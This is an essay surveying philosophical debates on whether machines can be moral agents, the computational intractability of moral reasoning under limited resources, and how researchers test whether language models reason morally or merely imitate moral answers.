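For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The Andersons' medicine robot can cause both, since a patient may come to harm if it fails to e-mail the doctor. The robot is interactive because it responds to the doctor's figures and the patient's answer. It is autonomous in the thin sense that its duty scores change over time even if nobody touches it. But it isn't adaptable on the ward, because it learned its rule beforehand from the ethicists' cases and nothing that happens there changes the rule. By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, it therefore isn't a moral agent.

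Suppose the manufacturer lets a new model revise its rule based on how patients fare, and the new model still gives the ethicists' answer in all eighteen cases. Only the new model is a moral agent in this sense, although the two robots treat every patient the same way. Being a moral agent in this sense doesn't make a robot preferable. A cautious hospital might choose the old model, because the new one could change its rule for the worse.

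To distinguish good agents from evil ones, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold. A function *f* turns the observed features into a number, and people choose a tolerance *t*. The agent is morally good if

*f*(observed features) ≤ *t*

at all times, and evil if it ever exceeds the tolerance. For a spam filter that learns its owner's preferences, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a filter that misplaces 8 messages in 1,000 is good, and one that misplaces 15 is evil.

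By this measure, a filter that loses seven newsletters and a hospital's offer of a transplant is also good, because every mistake counts equally. A designer could give urgent messages more weight, but the designer would have to use moral judgement to choose the weights. Floridi and Sanders accept that people must use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. People can use the threshold to check a machine's conduct against a standard, whether or not the machine understands that standard.

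Many people will think that a spam filter is too trivial to be a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders go beyond this example and imagine Menace running a commercial computer game. In their view, Menace would be behaving unethically if it kept losing after having time to learn, because players would win too easily and might stop buying the game. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises both their notion of morality and their use of the three criteria.

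Floridi and Sanders have two replies. Their criteria exclude most objects, including an ordinary thermostat and a magnetic knife strip. They also use "moral agent" in a modest sense, so calling a spam filter a moral agent does not imply that it has a mind or deserves blame. This makes the spam filter a less embarrassing example, but it also means that they disagree with Véliz less than it appears. She could accept that a filter is a source of good and evil and still deny that it acts for moral reasons.

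### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders call their approach "mind-less morality". They hold that an agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the source of. To be responsible, and so deserve praise or blame, it must also have had the right intentions. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and didn't mean to marry his mother. He was still the source of both evils, so on this account he was accountable for them but not responsible.

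Search-and-rescue dogs are a closer parallel to machines. A dog that finds a missing child does something morally good, although the search is only a game to it. Parents also evaluate the behaviour of children who are too young to be responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders conclude that people can morally assess an agent without asking whether it deserves blame.

In *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma instead ties moral agency to a kind of accountability that includes moral responsibility. Floridi and Sanders would say that he has reduced all moral assessment to the kind a court makes. The dog supports their claim that some assessment doesn't involve blame. It is less clear that the dog is a *moral* agent, since Véliz's hurricane is also a source of harm. Floridi and Sanders themselves compare re-engineering a harmful program to building higher river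 banks. Unlike a hurricane or a river, the dog adapts, but adapting to rewards may have nothing to do with morality.

Their distinction is useful in practice, even if its name is misleading. It lets people deal with a program that causes harm without first finding a person to blame. Floridi and Sanders suggest monitoring and modifying the program, disconnecting it from the network or, in the worst case, deleting it without a backup, much as antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files. They also think that programs could follow most of a professional code written for software engineers, although it is hard to see how an ordinary program could obey the instruction to improve public understanding. Behdadi and Munthe see an advantage in treating a machine's wrongdoing as more than bad luck or a technical fault, but they warn that doing so can create a responsibility gap.

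Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), use the same levels of abstraction to argue that a machine's accountability doesn't excuse its designer. A machine that rewrites its own program may change so much that nobody can find its designer's intentions at any level. But the designer set the limits within which the machine could change, and so remains responsible for the direction it took.

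### The problem of other minds

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues more directly against requiring inner mental states for moral agency. The argument relies on the problem of other minds, which is that nobody can observe another being's experiences. A nurse, for example, treats a colleague as a moral agent because she sees the colleague sit with a frightened patient, even though she can't observe the colleague's compassion. If moral agency required an inner state that nobody could check, people would have no right to be confident that anyone else was a moral agent. Tollon concludes that the requirement is unsound and that the criteria should concern what an entity does.

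*Do others mind?* (2021) goes further than Floridi and Sanders on responsibility. It argues that a machine may one day be responsible for something when no human is, whether or not anyone could punish the machine. Floridi and Sanders hold that a machine without intentions is at most accountable.

Tollon's argument shows how people identify moral agents, but not what makes something a moral agent. We may never find out whether a dead witness lied or made an honest mistake, but lying still requires an intention to deceive. Moral agency may likewise require an inner state that people can only infer.

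Behdadi and Munthe discuss a proposal by Linda Johansson that makes this gap easier to see. Johansson allows that moral agents may need beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness. Like Davenport, she would give a machine the benefit of the doubt if it shows the outward signs people normally rely on to recognise these states. Someone who accepts her proposal can hold humans and robots to the same standard and still require inner states. Behdadi and Munthe therefore think that doubts about other minds don't by themselves justify a new concept of moral agency.

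People also have evidence beyond behaviour when they judge one another. The nurse knows that she feels compassion, and her colleague has the same kind of body and brain and grew up in a similar way. She has no such evidence about a robot. Tollon can answer that few people think about brains before they trust a colleague, and that nobody knows which similarities matter. These points leave his opponents with an uncertain inference, but they don't make their requirement meaningless.

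### Moral appearances

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh wants to include machines in moral discussion without giving up the common intuition that humans have some special relation to morality. He thinks Floridi and Sanders give up that intuition when they lower the threshold for moral agency. He proposes asking about the moral significance of how machines appear, instead of how moral they really are.

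In *Moral appearances* (2010), Coeckelbergh considers robots that could learn to display emotions. If morality depends on emotions, a robot that only follows rules might resemble a psychopath. A robot that showed something like guilt or remorse after a mistake, and changed its conduct, might at least be quasi-moral. He points out that human morality relies on appearances too. When a colleague apologises, people look at her face and listen to her voice without demanding proof of what she feels.

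However, people care whether remorse is real or only apparent. If they discover that a swindler rehearsed his apology, they say he was never sorry and stop trusting him. A defender of Coeckelbergh can reply that they discovered this through further appearances, such as his cheerful messages to a friend. This reply explains how people can correct their mistakes about who is sorry. It works less well for a robot that always displays remorse at the right moments and never does anything to contradict it, because no further appearance would show whether the remorse was real. People could live with such a robot without answering that question, but this wouldn't show that the question was meaningless.

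### Whom to include in a practice

Behdadi and Munthe propose replacing the question of whether machines can be moral agents with the question of how far, and in what way, people should include machines in practices that normally presume moral agency. They think the original question is unhelpful because philosophers use "moral agent" in so many senses that many apparent opponents may not disagree, and because the dispute gives little guidance to a hospital deciding what to do with a robot. People could discuss the new question without using the term "moral agent".

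A ward has several such practices. Staff correct one another's mistakes, ask colleagues to explain their decisions, trust experienced colleagues to use their discretion, and blame those who are careless. The hospital could ask the medicine robot for its reasons and correct its mistakes without letting it override a patient or blaming it for a death. The hospital would need to justify each choice separately, based on how useful the robot is, what harm it could do and how its presence would affect relations among the staff.

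Other philosophers have made suggestions that fit this approach. Sven Nyholm suggests that people and machines working together could share agency and responsibility. John Sullins compares robots to dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. Behdadi and Munthe think a growing child may be a better comparison for very advanced machines, because people gradually change how they treat a child as its abilities develop. As a precaution in doubtful cases, they would also rather treat some entities as moral agents by mistake than exclude real ones. But including a machine by mistake can also do harm, especially if a manufacturer uses it as an excuse.

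A practice may be wrong about whom it includes or excludes. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, and many societies have refused to treat slaves as full members of the moral community. If practice alone decided who was a moral agent, the pigs would have been moral agents for as long as the trials continued. Behdadi and Munthe can avoid this conclusion because they ask whom people *should* include, which allows them to criticise existing practices.

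But the natural criticism of the trials, that a pig can't understand a charge of murder, is a claim about the pig's capacities. Behdadi and Munthe allow such claims as reasons for or against inclusion, so they have changed why we ask about capacities, but we still need the answers. If they relied only on social benefits, people might have to hold infants responsible whenever doing so was useful, a problem they raise themselves.

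Behdadi and Munthe also acknowledge a problem they call the demarcation problem. A rule that excludes machines may exclude humans who ought to be included, and a rule that includes those humans may also include machines. Suppose a hospital ward blames only those who can follow an explanation of what they did wrong. This rule may rightly spare a patient with severe dementia, but it could allow blame for a language model that discusses its errors fluently. Adding "and is human" would exclude the model but wouldn't explain why being human matters. Behdadi and Munthe say they don't know how serious the problem is.

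### Joining capacities and practices

In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) proposes a theory to bridge capacity-based and practice-based accounts of moral agency. He describes moral agency as a "co-construction". He argues that engineers should build moral machines from the bottom up and pay close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work.

Childhood shows how capacities and practices could develop together. Parents ask a three-year-old why she hit her brother long before she can give a good answer, and their questions teach her to look for reasons. As she gets better at this, they expect more of her. Questioning develops this capacity only in a learner who already has some of it, and a pig could not learn to justify itself this way. An account that includes both capacities and practices could therefore explain why it was a mistake to put pigs on trial but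 makes sense to question the child.

The same test could apply to a robot. After a nurse explains why the robot's reminder humiliated a patient, she has a reason to expect more of it if it becomes more tactful with other patients in different situations, but not if it only repeats her explanation. The test doesn't settle which capacities a machine needs at the start, so combining capacities with practices won't resolve the disagreement between Véliz and Semler.

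### What "authentic" can still mean

Anyone who judges only by conduct cannot require felt experience for authentic moral cognition, but can still distinguish real moral conduct from a show of it. Floridi and Sanders distinguish the two by whether the machine acts on rules it has changed through its own interactions or on rules that somebody else fixed. This is a weak form of having one's own values, because even a spam filter can change its rules without evaluating whether the change was an improvement.

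Philosophers who emphasise practice can set a higher standard and call a robot's apology authentic if the robot can explain what it did wrong, accepts correction and acts differently afterwards, even when nobody is watching. The apology is fake if the robot makes it only to end a complaint. Authenticity in this sense takes time to establish, and a robot could lose it through later conduct, as the swindler does. This standard does not address whether the robot actually feels sorry for a patient, which she may also want to know.

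## How much moral reasoning a machine with limited resources can do

A moral agent has to decide in the time it has. A machine has limited memory and can take only so many steps before, say, a patient needs an answer, so it may be unable to finish a moral calculation even if moral cognition is computable. Computer scientists have proved that following several ethical theories would require solving problems that no known algorithm can always solve in a reasonable number of steps. How much this matters depends on whether a moral agent needs perfect answers, and people are evidently moral agents without them.

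### Easy to check and hard to find

The care robot's thirty possible errands pose the same problem as the salad bar, because errands interact. Turning a patient in bed does more good once her painkiller is working, and vacuuming the corridor spoils the benefit of dimming the lights for a nap. With *n* errands there are again 2ⁿ − 1 sets to compare. Thirty errands form 1,073,741,823 sets, which would take 34 years to compare at one set per second.

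Each extra errand doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more errands by the same deadline. A computer that checks a billion sets of errands per second needs about a second for thirty errands, 13 days for fifty and about 37 years for sixty. (Stenseke's preprint gives 37 billion years for sixty, but that is the time at one set per second.) The number of possibilities grows even faster if the order of the errands matters. For example, ten errands form 1,023 sets but 9,864,100 sequences.

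A small restriction can make the problem easy. If the robot may run at most two errands per round, thirty errands leave only 465 options, which it can compare in under eight minutes at one per second. The number of options grows roughly with the square of *n*, so the problem is tractable.

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in a polynomial number of steps. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in a polynomial number of steps, whether or not any algorithm can find one that quickly.

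Suppose the robot's designers give each errand a score and each pair of errands a bonus or a penalty, and a nurse asks whether any set of errands scores at least 100. With thirty errands, there are 30 scores and 435 bonuses or penalties. Anyone who finds such a set can prove it by adding at most 465 numbers, so the question is in NP. But in the worst case, the number of steps every known method needs to find such a set grows exponentially with the number of errands.

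A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP, where "fast" again means in polynomial time. Choosing the best set of errands is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem both quickly and correctly in every case.

Some moral problems seem to be harder still. The class PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and they include many planning problems, partly because the shortest working plan may be too long to check quickly.

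### What three ethical theories ask of a machine

The errand problem assumes that the robot already knows how much good each set of errands would do. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so a machine that follows their theory also has to predict outcomes, and Stenseke finds that this is hard too. Engineers often make such predictions with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events affect the probability of which others. In one example, public holidays and rain affect whether a station's staff are stressed, and their stress affects whether a trolley runs away.

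If the events form a single chain, a computer can find the probability of the last event in a number of steps proportional to the chain's length. For networks in general, finding the exact probability is NP-hard, and so is approximating it with guaranteed accuracy. An engineer could use only simple networks, but these may leave out the cause that matters.

The world may also change while the machine deliberates. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter learns what a child is doing only by watching that child, and meanwhile the unwatched children may get into mischief. Dividing attention in this way is, in general, at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and so is approximating the best schedule. Finding the best plan is undecidable if the machine must plan for an unlimited future in surroundings it can only partly observe.

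Deontologists judge acts by rules or duties. A machine that has stored "if X, do Y" for every situation needs little computation to look up the answer, but somebody has to work out Y for every X beforehand, and the machine has to recognise X when it happens. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child with a careless remark, and nobody could list all such remarks in advance.

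The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. An agent that applies it by checking *n* possible actions against its own *p* preferences makes *n* × *p* checks. A judge who used this version could never send anyone to prison, because he wouldn't want to go there himself. If he instead considers the preferences of *o* other people, he makes *n* × *p* × *o* checks. With ten actions, five preferences per person and twenty other people, the total rises from 50 to 1,000. A computer can easily make 1,000 checks, but this count leaves out the hard part, which is finding out what the twenty people want.

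Rules require much more computation when their justification depends on what other people will do. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing only their own strategy. A community might want the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, but finding it is NP-hard, and so in general is finding one that comes close. Predicting other people also takes a lot of computation. If a robot considers four possible models of the people it deals with and follows "she thinks that I think" through four levels, it has to solve 4⁴ = 256 planning problems, each of which is PSPACE-complete in general.

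More computing power doesn't always lead to better conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Perfectly rational players who know that they will play exactly 100 rounds betray each other in the last round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning they betray each other in every earlier round. Stenseke cites the game theorist Abraham Neyman, who proved in 1985 that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

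Under virtue ethics, most of the computation happens during learning, because people acquire virtues through experience. The difficulty is that a learner may need a very large number of examples. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every case, so that there are 1,024 possible cases. After a machine has learned the right verdict in 1,000 of them, there are still nearly 17 million ways to fill in the other 24 verdicts, all consistent with what it has seen. It can choose between them only by making an assumption, such as that similar cases deserve similar verdicts. The assumption may be false, and an unlucky selection of examples can mislead the machine badly.

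Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is mostly about exact solutions, because accepting an approximation requires saying how close to the best answer is close enough, and this may differ from case to case. His conclusion therefore applies to a machine that always does what a theory ranks highest. Many moral philosophers think people are required only to avoid what is impermissible, and a machine might do that without ever finding the best option. But it would still have to recognise what is impermissible, which can also be hard.

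### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke also applies these limits to people, in what he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis. It builds on the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij's 2008 proposal that human minds can compute only what is tractable. If this is true of moral cognition, psychologists should reject any explanation of a moral judgement that would require the brain to solve an intractable problem. Philosophers could also use complexity theory to work out which problems they can reasonably expect a follower of a given moral theory to solve.

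The thesis seems more useful to psychologists than to moral philosophers. A psychologist who claims that people compute the best outcome in every situation has to explain how they do it in a few seconds. A utilitarian philosopher can reply that her theory defines what makes an act right without telling people how to decide. She may advise them to follow simple rules that usually lead to good results. Stenseke himself suggests that consequentialism may work better as an ideal than as a decision method, but he asks what moral theorizing is for if it can't inform decisions.

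Applying the thesis to psychology also needs care, because someone who finds that an account of human judgement is intractable can restrict the cases it covers instead of dropping it. Mikhail's grammar of moral judgement, for example, could be tractable for short stories about trolleys and intractable for long plans.

### Whether rules are cheaper than outcomes

Many researchers in machine ethics assume that a machine needs less computation to follow rules than to weigh outcomes. Some psychological evidence suggests a similar difference in people. In experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues, a demanding second task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements. This finding about human minds doesn't show that one ethical theory is computationally simpler than another.

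Early results on the computational complexity of moral theories conflict. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three theories and analysed how long it would take to meet it. Hedonism was the least complex, and consequentialism and deontology were equally complex.

Thirteen years later, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, asked how hard it is to judge an existing plan, such as a robot's plan to announce tea and then serve it to Bob and Alice. They found that the difficulty differs greatly between moral theories. They judged whole plans because an action that does harm by itself may be necessary for a greater benefit later.

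In their version of deontology, every action has a score for how good or bad it is in itself, and a plan is permissible if no action in it has a negative score. A computer can check this by looking at each action once.

Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle is harder to apply. It permits a plan only if any harm at the end would have happened no matter which of its actions the robot had left out. In a plan with thirty actions, the robot could have left out more than a billion different combinations. A computer can easily confirm that a plan fails if it is given a combination whose omission would have prevented the harm, but making sure that no such combination exists is much harder. Problems with this pattern belong to a class called co-NP, and Lindner and colleagues proved that this one is among the hardest in the class. The principle of double effect is equally hard to check, because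 the computer has to work out whether a harm was a means to the goal.

Utilitarianism was the hardest to check. To approve a plan, a utilitarian has to know that no other plan would lead to a better final state, and deciding this is PSPACE-complete.

The results of Reynolds and of Lindner and colleagues can both be right, because how hard a moral theory is to compute depends on how one turns it into a task. Deontology takes little computation in Lindner and colleagues' setup because somebody has already decided how bad each action is. If a machine had to work this out itself, for example by asking whether everyone could follow the same maxim, it might need as much computation as a utilitarian machine. Lindner and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that stored moral judgements are easy to apply, but they don't show that duties are easy to discover.

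A small experiment illustrates the same point. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, simulated ten situations, each with a set of possible actions. Every action had a value between −40 and +40, chosen at random, which a program could discover only by trying the action. Three programs each made 300 decisions:

- **The explorer** tried every action once, and from then on compared all the recorded values each time and chose the best.
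- **The satisficer** repeated any action it knew to have a positive value, and tried a new one only if it hadn't found one yet.
- **The rule-maker** explored in the same way as the explorer, but then stored its result as a rule, such as "in situation 4, do action 2".

All three programs stabilized after about 100 decisions. The satisficer was much faster than the explorer, but its actions were only satisfactory. The rule-maker did as well as the explorer with one-twentieth of the resources. Stenseke and Balkenius compare the rule-maker to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would produce the most good.

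The saving depends on the same situations recurring and the values of the actions staying the same. If the ten situations came up equally often, the rule-maker met each of them about thirty times. It spent about ten of those encounters exploring, so each rule was useful about twenty times. The values of the actions never changed, but on a hospital ward the best response to a patient's refusal may be different tomorrow, and the stored rule would then be wrong. The explorer and the rule-maker also had to try every action, including the worst ones, and a hospital couldn't let a robot learn about doses this way. Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that exploration makes sense only if no action is devastating, and that real environments are far more complex than theirs.

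### Breadth and depth

A machine that can't consider everything has to choose what to leave out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes this choice with two quantities. Breadth is how much of the moral world the machine represents, and depth is how far into the future it follows the consequences of an action. A hospital robot with great breadth and little depth might consider how an action would affect every patient on the ward, but only over the next hour. A robot with little breadth and great depth might consider the effects on one patient over the next year and ignore the others.

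Kanwal and colleagues define breadth by drawing the situation as a network. Each point stands for a person or other being that matters morally, and a line joins two points if one being directly affects the other. The machine may simplify the network by merging several beings into one point, but it must then treat them all the same way. The breadth *b* is the number of points plus the number of lines in the simplified network. The depth *H* is the number of steps into the future the machine works out.

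They measure the cost of a bad simplification as regret:

regret = value of the best possible action − value of the action chosen

Both values include all future consequences, even those the machine didn't consider. A machine with zero regret has chosen as well as one with unlimited resources would have.

Kanwal and colleagues then propose a simple model of what breadth and depth cost. A machine with a budget of *B* can afford any combination for which

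α*b* + β*bHᵖ* ≤ *B*

The first term is the resources needed to represent the network, and the second is the resources needed to follow it through time. The constants α and β scale the two terms, and *p* sets how quickly the second grows with depth. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 100, the condition becomes *b*(1 + *H*) ≤ 100. A breadth of 10 then allows a depth of 9, a breadth of 20 allows a depth of 4, and a breadth of 50 allows a depth of only 1. If *p* is 2, looking further ahead takes more resources, and a breadth of 10 allows a depth of only 3.

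This model leaves out most of the difficulty that NP-hardness describes. It counts the computation needed to follow one course of action, but a planner may have to compare many. A machine facing nine yes-or-no choices in a row has 512 possible courses of action, and one facing thirty has more than a billion. Kanwal and colleagues include this search in their general account of the computation required, but drop it from the simple model to isolate the trade-off between breadth and depth. The depths above are therefore optimistic for a machine that has to plan a long series of actions.

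### Sanctioning the wrong account

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate regret with a social network of five users. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and the fifth, the connector, is the only link between the two pairs. At the start, the extremists have a polarisation of 1, the connector 0.6 and the moderates 0. A moderation program can sanction any of them, once. A sanction immediately lowers a user's polarisation to 0.2 and reduces their influence on others, but it causes resentment, which raises polarisation later and fades slowly.

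The welfare of the network at any moment is

*U* = −(1/5) Σ *s*ᵥ² − (0.1/6) Σ (*s*ᵤ − *s*ᵥ)²

Here *s*ᵥ is the polarisation of user *v*. The first sum runs over the five users and the second over the six links between them, so welfare falls when users are polarised or when linked users disagree. Each moment counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

Suppose the program is choosing between sanctioning only the extremists and sanctioning the connector as well. At the first moment, welfare is about −0.025 if it sanctions all three, because nobody's polarisation is above 0.2, and about −0.105 if it spares the connector. Sanctioning all three is also better at the second moment. But by the third, working through the equations gives −0.109 for sanctioning all three and −0.093 for sparing the connector, because the sanctioned connector's resentment has started to spread through the network.

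A program that looks only a short way ahead therefore makes the wrong choice. The totals are all negative, so the better option in each row is the one closer to zero:

| Depth | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

At depth 2, the program sanctions all three users. At depth 10, it spares the connector, which is also the best choice with no limit on depth. The depth-2 program's regret is the difference between the two totals in the last row, about 0.32.

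Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the program merges the extremists and the connector into one point, it can't sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector. Its regret is again about 0.32, however far ahead it searches. If it merges only the two extremists, it can still find the best option. Leaving out distinctions that don't affect the decision helps, but the program has to identify them first, which is much like the problem of relevance that McDowell's argument raises.

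The example shows that an agent with the right values, a correct model of the world and flawless arithmetic can still act wrongly because it stops reasoning too soon. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers to produce this effect, so the example doesn't show how often real moderation systems make such mistakes. They also assume that the program knows exactly how resentment spreads. A real program would have to estimate this, and looking further ahead with a bad estimate could make its decision worse.

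### Whether Bounded Morality is neutral between theories

Kanwal and colleagues describe the main ethical theories as strategies that work well under different limits, and say they aren't arguing for any one of them. Utilitarianism adds up the welfare of many people. Contractualism considers few people but examines each person's objections in depth. Deontology saves effort by ruling out some actions in advance, virtue ethics replaces calculation with trained habits, and care ethics concentrates on close relationships. On this view, people with the same values may disagree because they have divided their limited resources differently.

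Some moral disagreements may plausibly arise because people with the same goal use different shortcuts to pursue it. Two doctors may both want to do the most good, but one thinks about the whole waiting list and the other about what will happen to the patient in front of her. In Levine and colleagues' resource-rational contractualism, rules and welfare calculations are also ways to save effort, but the goal is to reach an agreement.

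But the framework measures every strategy against one standard, which is already close to utilitarianism. The welfare function is a sum of terms for individuals and for pairs of individuals, and the value of an action is the discounted sum of welfare over time. A contractualist who cares about the worst-off person in a large group can't in general express her standard as a sum of this kind. The framework treats her as using a different method to approximate the sum, and it counts any result she prefers that lowers the sum as regret.

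A Kantian has a similar complaint. She may think it is wrong to sanction the connector, even if doing so would improve the total, because he may have done nothing except know people on both sides. Sanctioning him also comes out worse in the model at depth 10, but only because his resentment spreads. With different numbers, punishing him would come out better, and the Kantian's refusal would count as a shortcut that lowers the total.

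The discount rate is also a moral choice. At 0.9 per step, a harm fifty steps away counts about 0.5% as much as the same harm today. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones would reject that discount, and a planner with her values might need to search much further ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues can reply that regret requires only some fixed standard, and that another researcher could use a different one. This is a fair defence of the idea of regret, since a contractualist could measure how far a machine falls short of her own ideal. But it weakens the claim that the rival theories are strategies for approximating the same thing, because the theories have different ideals.

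### Hard problems and ordinary cases

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for the problem fails on some inputs, but these inputs may be rare or may never come up on a ward. A robot with five errands has only 31 sets to compare. Real problems also often have structure that makes them easier. If errands interact only when they are in the same room, the robot can plan each room separately. Six rooms with five errands each then require 6 × 31 = 186 comparisons instead of more than a billion.

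The principle of double effect is also hard to check for arbitrary plans. But the bystander at the railway switch has a plan with only one action, so people can judge the case in seconds, even if the general problem is intractable. Psychologists and philosophers usually choose short cases like this one, and success on them is weak evidence of how well a person or machine would judge a plan with hundreds of steps.

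An approximation may also be enough. Suppose that certain pairs of patients could infect each other, and a hospital wants to separate every such pair by moving as few patients as possible into single rooms. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard. But the hospital can quickly find a solution that moves at most twice that many patients by choosing a pair that is still together, moving both patients, and repeating until no such pairs are left. No patient belongs to two of the chosen pairs, and any solution must move at least one patient from each, so moving both patients at most doubles the minimum.

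Some problems don't have an approximation of this kind. Stenseke points out that dividing attention between restless children and finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare are hard even to approximate. For these, a designer can still use a method that usually works, but it offers no guarantee when it fails.

People face the same limits, at least if human moral cognition is computation, and they seem to cope by thinking less. Colin Camerer and colleagues analysed data from many games and estimated that people reason through only about one and a half levels of "she thinks that I think" on average. A nurse planning her round starts with the urgent errands and fits in the others where she can, rather than comparing a billion sets of errands. We wouldn't deny that she is a moral agent just because a better round was possible.

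Like the undecidability results, the intractability results are therefore a poor argument against artificial moral agents, since the same argument would rule out human ones too. Anyone who claims that people find good answers by some means other than computation would need evidence that people reliably solve hard problems that defeat every fast algorithm. The results do undermine any promise of a machine that always finds the best action. They don't support the idea that a faster machine is more of a moral agent, since a machine could examine a billion sets of errands without understanding why any of them matters.

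### When an approximation is good enough

Engineers can test a quick method on problems small enough to solve exactly. For a round with ten errands, a computer can compare all 1,023 possible sets of errands and measure how far the robot's choice falls short of the best one. This is impractical with sixty errands, so they need either a proof like the one about infectious patients or a reason to think large rounds resemble small ones. They should also take test cases from the place where the robot will work, because a method that does well on random problems may fail on those in a particular ward.

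Engineers can also give the machine more time and check whether its decision changes. The moderation program chooses differently at depth 10 than at depth 2, which shows that depth 2 wasn't enough. If a decision stays the same as the depth increases, the engineers have some reason to trust it, although a consequence further in the future could still reverse it. This test doesn't reveal a missing distinction, however. The program that merges the connector with the extremists gives the same wrong answer at every depth, and its designers would have to test it with a more detailed network to discover the error.

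A machine with low average regret can still be unsafe. One robot might lose one unit of welfare in each of a hundred cases, while another loses nothing in ninety-nine cases and a hundred units in the last. Their average regret is the same, so replacing either robot with the other would not be moral progress as Kanwal and colleagues define it. But a hospital would have good reason to prefer the first robot if the second one's single failure was a death. It would also want to know whether the losses always fall on the same people, such as patients who rarely complain.

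It is more realistic to compare the machine with people who have the same information and deadline than with perfection. A robot that plans better rounds than experienced nurses may be good enough even if its rounds are far from optimal. But the robot and the nurses could neglect the same patients, so the hospital also needs people with more time to review some of the decisions afterwards.

All these tests require somebody to decide how much loss is acceptable. In the moderation example, doing nothing has a value of −1.348. The short-sighted program sanctions all three users, which raises the value to −0.955. The best choice raises it to −0.634, so the program achieves about 55 per cent of the possible improvement. That might be acceptable if the program had to act within a second, but not if it had a day. The connector might object in either case, because the program punished him for nothing.

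## Whether language models reason morally or imitate moral reasoning

Language models answer moral questions, although nobody writes moral rules for them to apply. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing, which includes moral philosophy, advice columns and debates about trolley problems. Developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. The model may therefore give a good answer because it responds to what matters in the case, or because the answer resembles what people have written about similar cases.

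### The facsimile problem

A language model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and their roadmap distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Tests designed for people don't help much in detecting such imitation because, according to UAB, models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral questions experts have devised and the commentary on the answers.

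The roadmap recommends adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test presents an unfamiliar case in which the familiar-looking answer is wrong, so a model that only imitates moral reasoning is likely to fail. A confirmatory test is designed to find evidence that the relevant considerations lead to the model's answer.

One of the roadmap's cases involves artificial insemination that makes a father his child's half-brother. This could happen if an infertile man's own father donates sperm to the man's wife. The usual reasons for condemning incest don't apply, because no relatives have sex and the egg and sperm come from people who aren't related by blood. A model that goes by resemblance may still condemn the arrangement as incest. A competent judge would ask whether the wife agreed freely, what the family will tell the child, and how the grandfather will treat a grandchild who is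 also his child.

A tester can then change one detail at a time. The verdict should change if the wife agreed only because her husband threatened to leave her, but not if the clinic moves to another street. Haas and colleagues use the term "moral multidimensionality" to mean that many features can affect a verdict and context determines which ones do. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine to hide a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The format of a question shouldn't matter either, but the roadmap cites a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open response.

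Moral pluralism is harder to deal with because norms differ between cultures, so a judgement that seems mistaken in one may be reasonable in another. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop separate tests for different cultures.

Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the roadmap, doesn't believe current systems have moral competence. The argument about imitation supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown these systems have it, since a competent judge and a good imitator could both pass the existing tests. The half-brother case will lose its value as a test once later models learn from discussions of it.

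### What researchers have tested

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with reference answers from sources such as crowd workers or experts. Sixty-six used a fixed set of cases, which may have appeared in newer models' training data. Thirty-three asked for justifications and 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether the models reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave. A model might say that deceiving a friend is wrong because it betrays her trust, when it reached that verdict only because "deceive" and "wrong" often occur together.

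Almost all the papers also tested models on cases from which people had already removed the irrelevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. The figure is rhetorical, but McDowell would agree with the criticism.

They also propose checking whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. These checks would replace scoring against a single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems.

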